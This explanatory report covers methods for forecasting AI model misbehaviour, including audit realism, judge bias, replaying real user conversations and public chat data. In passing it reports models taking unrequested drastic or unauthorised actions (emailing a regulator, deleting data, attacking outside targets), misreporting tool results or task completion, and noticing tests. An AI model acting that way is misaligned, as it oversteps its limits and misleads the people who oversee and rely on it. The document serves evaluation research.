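The realism win rate also depends on which transcript the judge reads first. Researchers later tested this with ten audits and ten WildChat conversations, showing every pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to judge an audit real when it came second, depending on the scenario, and Opus 4.5 was 7 to 9 points more likely. In one pair, Sonnet judged a transcript to be carefully constructed when it came first and genuine research when it came second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024),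 in *Judging the Judges*, had already studied such position bias in 15 model judges on other tasks.

Showing each pair in both orders makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove all the error. Suppose a judge can always identify the audit, but in half the pairs it ignores this and picks whichever transcript came second. With balanced orders, the audit will still win 25% of the time. This may help explain why, in the same experiment, Sonnet gave the audits win rates of 28% to 45% with balanced orders, but when it rated each transcript separately, no audit scored higher than any real conversation.

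This kind of inflation can have added only a little to the 4.6% that standard Petri scored in the coding experiment. Order could affect the 32.8% more, because a judge may choose by position when two transcripts are hard to tell apart.

A weak judge can also make poor audits look realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each target model judge its own audits. Standard Petri's win rate was 66% with Haiku 4.5, well above parity, but 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. The same auditor produced all three sets of audits, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges' ability. A win rate means little unless the judge is named, and developers should choose a judge at least as capable as the target.

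### Improving the simulation with more computation

Early attempts to make audits more realistic relied on editing. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. These changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also surrounded opportunities for bad behaviour with more routine material, and some targets never noticed them. Those targets looked well behaved, but the test did not show how they would have acted if they had noticed.

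Another approach is to plan the simulated world in advance. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes an experiment in which language models wrote detailed plans of the files, tools and user before each audit. This made repeated runs much more alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked on the artificial setting in three of 80 ordinary audits and none of 80 planned ones, but even if planning had no effect, all three cases would fall in the same group one time in four.

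Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation on every message. The auditor drafts a message or tool result, and a copy of the target model explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing version. The fullest procedure starts with four drafts, revises each twice and compares the results in a knockout tournament. The table compares this procedure with standard Petri on about 149 seeds.

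| Target and judge | Win rate, standard | Win rate, refined | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Every model still recognised the audit in most pairs. The same model chose the most convincing messages and judged the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge, although initial checks with other judges also found gains.

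The changes in behaviour are hard to attribute to lower awareness, because refinement also changed the content of the audits. It replaced blunt harmful requests with gradual ones inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 complied with these more often. GPT-5.5 had scored badly mostly for drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits removed the conditions that had prompted them. The audits also drifted from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, a score for staying on the intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

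Using a similar amount of computation for longer audits with more attempts uncovered more concerning behaviour but produced less realistic transcripts. A developer who only wants to find failures may therefore do better with more attempts, while one who suspects that the model hides its behaviour has more reason to use that computation to improve realism.

The team also ran targets inside real coding programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the system prompt, tools and automatic reminders were real. The auditor still invented the user's messages and the tool results. The win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, and combining both methods gave the highest rate for every target. But when the auditor started from the first message of a real session and the judge compared the result with the original, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Earlier models had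 been close to chance on a similar comparison by Souly and colleagues. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, though the simulations in the two studies also differed.

### Realism borrowed from real data

The most realistic audits use the least synthetic material. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of conversations with coding assistants, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. Ninety of these audits, built from ten sessions, scored 42% for realism, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch.

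That result is partly due to the method. The judge saw the real opening as well as the synthetic ending, so a long genuine session could make the whole transcript look real despite a few invented messages. Comparing only the endings would test the auditor's writing more directly. Still, the target also sees the real opening, which may be enough to avoid suspicion. In all 900 audits, no target stated that it was in a test, and only five raised the possibility.

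Borrowing real material for synthetic coding transcripts carries a fairly low privacy risk, because system prompts and open-source code seldom describe anyone's private life and some users publish their sessions. Even so, Ahlqvist and colleagues could not release the Claude Code transcripts they used to measure realism, because the donors had agreed only to internal use. Measuring the win rate requires real transcripts even if the generator uses none.

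Using realistic material has much greater drawbacks for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, because that material would be the real conversations that developers turned to synthetic data to avoid using. A company with its own users can replay their conversations under privacy controls, but outside testers seldom have that option. OpenAI has done this to compare how often models recognize the replayed conversations and ordinary tests as tests.

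## Predictions checked against deployed systems

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release by having it reply to users' messages from past conversations and counting the bad replies. Researchers at OpenAI made such forecasts for three successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model and compared them with what happened after release. Their method, Deployment Simulation, uses real user messages and generates only the replies, so it shows how accurate a forecast can be without synthetic inputs. The team also compared the method with tests built to provoke failures.

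### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams and colleagues follow five steps:

1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
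3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for every behaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies it flags for a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, for example, researchers had it continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. In the formula for the real failure rate, R = Σ w_c · f_c, the shares w_c are estimated from the old conversations and the failure rates f_c from the new replies. The forecast can still be wrong if people use the new model differently or if the replay differs from the real service.

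The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

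The same grader labels the replayed and the real replies, so a forecast can match the measured outcome even when both are wrong. If the grader missed half the unsafe replies about self-harm in both sets, the two rates could still match, but the true rate would be twice as high as the measured one.

### Which failures became more common

Williams and colleagues compared how well Deployment Simulation and Challenging Prompts, the difficult safety tests that OpenAI already publishes with its models, predicted which problems would become more or less common after a release. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the behaviour's rate in real traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

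Extremism accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. That is fair, because the test has become too easy, but without extremism the simulation's lead is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts. The simulation's forecasts for extremism also relied on very few cases, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 conversations is two or three flagged replies.

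Only four of the 13 comparisons come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. Across all 20 behaviours, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### How close the predicted rates came

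OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 has an error of 2 whether the true figure is 5 or 20. The median error was 1.5. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91.

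These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and their rates often change little between models. A calculation from the published rates shows that assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5. On the measure Williams and colleagues chose in advance, which penalises forecasts for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome, the simulation beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average.

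The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
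| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was a success. Dishonesty about tools roughly tripled, and OpenAI could have known this before the release. The worst failure is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

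The self-harm row helps explain why the method predicts directions better than rates. The forecast of 5.5 is above GPT-5.2's observed rate of 5.1, but the team counted it as correctly predicting a fall because it is below GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 6.2. Comparing two simulated rates cancels any error that affects both models equally, but that error remains in a forecast of the rate itself.

The simulation did better when behaviour changed a lot. It beat the assumption of unchanged rates for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that a forecast of no change will look bad. The stronger argument for the simulation is that it can give warning of a change, which a forecast of no change never can.

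### Forecasts revised after the release

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team recorded them before seeing the results. The team filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April and looked at the outcomes the next day. The second version was still a fair test because the team had not yet seen the outcomes, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

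The first version's forecasts were closer to the outcomes on average than those from Challenging Prompts, but a lead that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the revised forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected a mistake that had understated the accuracy of Challenging Prompts, which raised the figure for the revised forecasts to 4.7%. Neither version was clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same.

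### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later users. This removed any difference in what people asked, but most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from the replay itself. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model slightly differently from the live service, and they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix was enough.

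The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the instructions and safeguards around its models. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might have served better.

The audit for unknown problems has had one success, which was finding calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the audit on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging because the older conversations did not contain the behaviour. However, calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer problems.

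### How often models recognised the tests

The team also had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

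This is good evidence that replayed conversations look ordinary to the model. It is weaker evidence about synthetic conversations in general, because the conventional tests covered only mathematics, coding and alignment. Some weren't synthetic, since AIME is a mathematics competition and SWE-Bench consists of problems from real software projects. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", which a carefully written message from an invented user in distress would not contain.

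In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, the model mentioned in its reasoning, without being asked, that it might be in such a test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were far closer to the real ones on this measure too.

### Real prompts on both sides of the comparison

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* contrasts the method's real conversations with synthetic test questions, then reports that "standard tests" predicted the right direction only 54% of the time. That figure is for Challenging Prompts, which also consists of real messages from ChatGPT users, selected by OpenAI because earlier models had answered them badly. It is therefore not evidence that synthetic tests predict less accurately than real data, though the article's contrast suggests this. Williams and colleagues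 explain the set's origin in a footnote and treat it as a strong example of a conventional test because it comes from real traffic.

The study therefore compares a random sample of real messages with a difficult one. It shows that selecting for difficulty can make a forecast less accurate, and synthetic stress sets usually favor difficult cases too. It doesn't show how much more accuracy a developer loses by inventing the messages, or whether a synthetic set that imitated the ordinary mix of traffic would predict as well as the replay.

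The team's treatment of Challenging Prompts does suggest how someone could find out. To turn a failure rate on these prompts into a forecast, they fitted a line for each behaviour,

log q = α · log x + β

to three earlier models, where x is a model's failure rate on the prompts and q is its rate in real traffic. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula. For harassment, this gave a forecast of 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt, so the formula predicted a rate of 0.7, while the observed rate was 11.4 and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine behaviours.

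A company with a synthetic stress set and some production traffic could do the same. It would run the set on several released models, fit the line, record a forecast for the next model, and later check it against production traffic. Three models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, and the company would have to start again if it changed the test set or the grader. Still, the procedure assumes only that the relation between test results and real failures stays stable, so the synthetic messages don't have to be realistic.

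### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may open files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and the files will have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, which makes part of the test data synthetic again.

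The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier results and read-only versions of some services. With all of these, the realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% is parity. The judge was GPT-5.4, the same model that invented the results. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at about the same rates as in the originals, though the differences were only just within the margin of error.

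OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Because both counts come from simulations, they can be used to compare the models, but not to estimate how often either takes such actions in real work. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use, because outside customers have different tasks.

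Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting an evaluation more often, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. In the tasks where neither Astra nor Sol voiced suspicion, serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra than for Sol. This offers some reassurance, though unvoiced suspicion could still matter. OpenAI considers the realism win rate, which was 42.6%, a better guide to realism than the rates of voiced suspicion, because the models in the original sessions may have been less inclined to comment.

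### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat dataset could replace it. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots differently and the models were much weaker. The team replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

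In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in ChatGPT, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. The researchers also ranked the models on each behaviour, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and real traffic was 0.57, roughly what results from swapping the first and third of five models. WildChat can therefore help an outsider spot a model unusually prone to some failure, but it can't reliably rank similar models.

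The paper and the blog post give different errors for the misaligned behaviours, which are mostly forms of dishonesty:

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error when it doesn't | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute these differences to the additional models, though the two lists of behaviours also differ slightly. They call the variation slight, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the method to a new model. If the figures are simple averages over models and the lists made no difference, the error for o3 and GPT-5 must have been around 5, twice that for the other three. The second row is relevant to outsiders, who usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the forecasts were only a little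 worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat did worst on six behaviours connected with agents, such as falsely reporting that a task is complete. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, because the six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours. A few extreme errors may have inflated it. A separate measure designed for rare events also found significantly larger errors for the six. WildChat did worse on them because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and hardly any involved tools. Even the "real" rates came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are less common than in coding products, so the method remains largely untested on such tasks.

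WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Anthropic's classifiers refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic than of WildChat, so other companies have reason to compare WildChat with their own traffic before relying on it.

### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare companies. Fifteen models from four companies each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 checked the replies for anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor. The two rankings of these models had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. These figures arise when one model is two places out of position and the others are in the same order.

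This is striking because the two tests have little in common. Petri's scenarios are long, synthetic and about dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat's prompts are short, real and mostly harmless. In 3% of the sampled WildChat conversations, there is only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, developers could learn something about rare and serious failures from an inexpensive test on public data. The second, less welcome explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as complying too readily or stating guesses as facts. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about deception or sabotage.

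The second explanation seems more likely, because general ability often produces high rank agreement elsewhere. Newer models did better on both tests, so ordering the models by release date might match either ranking fairly well. Comparing models released at about the same time, or scoring Petri's most serious scenarios separately, would help settle the question.

The data also have problems. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some models' names from their release dates. As the judge, GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models, which follow similar rules. Repeating the judging with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

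Petri, which is wholly synthetic, and WildChat, a sample of real prompts, ranked the models in almost the same order, which is mildly encouraging for anyone choosing between models. But neither test is production traffic, and two tests can agree closely while both miss something that happens after release. WildChat's failure rates for individual behaviours matched ChatGPT's actual rates much less well than its overall ranking matched Petri's.

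### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not propose to replace stress tests with replay. In its experiments, replay could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a sample would need about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs at that rate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it, while a service that handled 100 million would have ten such failures on average.

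More computing power helps only up to a point. A larger replay of old conversations covers more of what people have already asked, but it doesn't cover what they will ask when a model gains a new ability, or the attacks that someone will design for the new model. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, which is importance weighting again. They acknowledge that this would not work for dangers that replaying old conversations never triggers.

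Tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the argument. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged neither model at its highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Employees' daily coding tasks would rarely create such a situation, so replaying them could easily miss the behaviour.

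The 60 runs don't show how often the failure would happen in the real world. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. But the institute based the test on recent cases where AI models attacked real software projects. The synthetic test found a failure worth fixing, and the replay gave OpenAI a better idea of what to expect in ordinary use.

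### Surveys of failures that passed testing

Few companies publish forecasts that outsiders can check, but surveys give a rough idea of how often tests miss failures. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 organisations. Half had released an AI agent or feature in the past year that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. The most common complaint about automated tests, from 29%, was that they matched real outcomes poorly.

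Later surveys by the same outlet produced very different figures. In August 2026, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one such failure in front of customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In October, 42% said that failures had slipped past testing, and about half of those failures had reached customers (Kota, 2026, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*). If about half of the companies reporting these failures had one reach customers, the share with a failure in front of customers fell from 61% to about 21% in two months, even though the August question covered a whole year. Companies can't have improved that fast. Kota also gives the usual range in these surveys as 42% to 52%, which excludes the August result.

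The most likely causes are differences in the questions and in the people who answered. Each survey drew a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. The August survey had only 140 respondents, which would give a margin of error of at least eight percentage points even if they were a random sample. People who have just dealt with an embarrassing failure may also be more eager to answer questions about reliability.

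A survey of this kind counts companies with at least one failure, so even an accurate one would not measure how good the tests are. A company that releases more features has more chances to have a failure. If a company releases 20 features in a year and each has a 3% chance of failing a customer after passing its tests, the company has a 46% chance of at least one failure, even though 97% of its decisions to release were sound. The published results show that many companies have released something that passed every internal test and then failed a customer. They don't show how many faults the tests caught, how serious the missed ones were or whether the tests used synthetic data.
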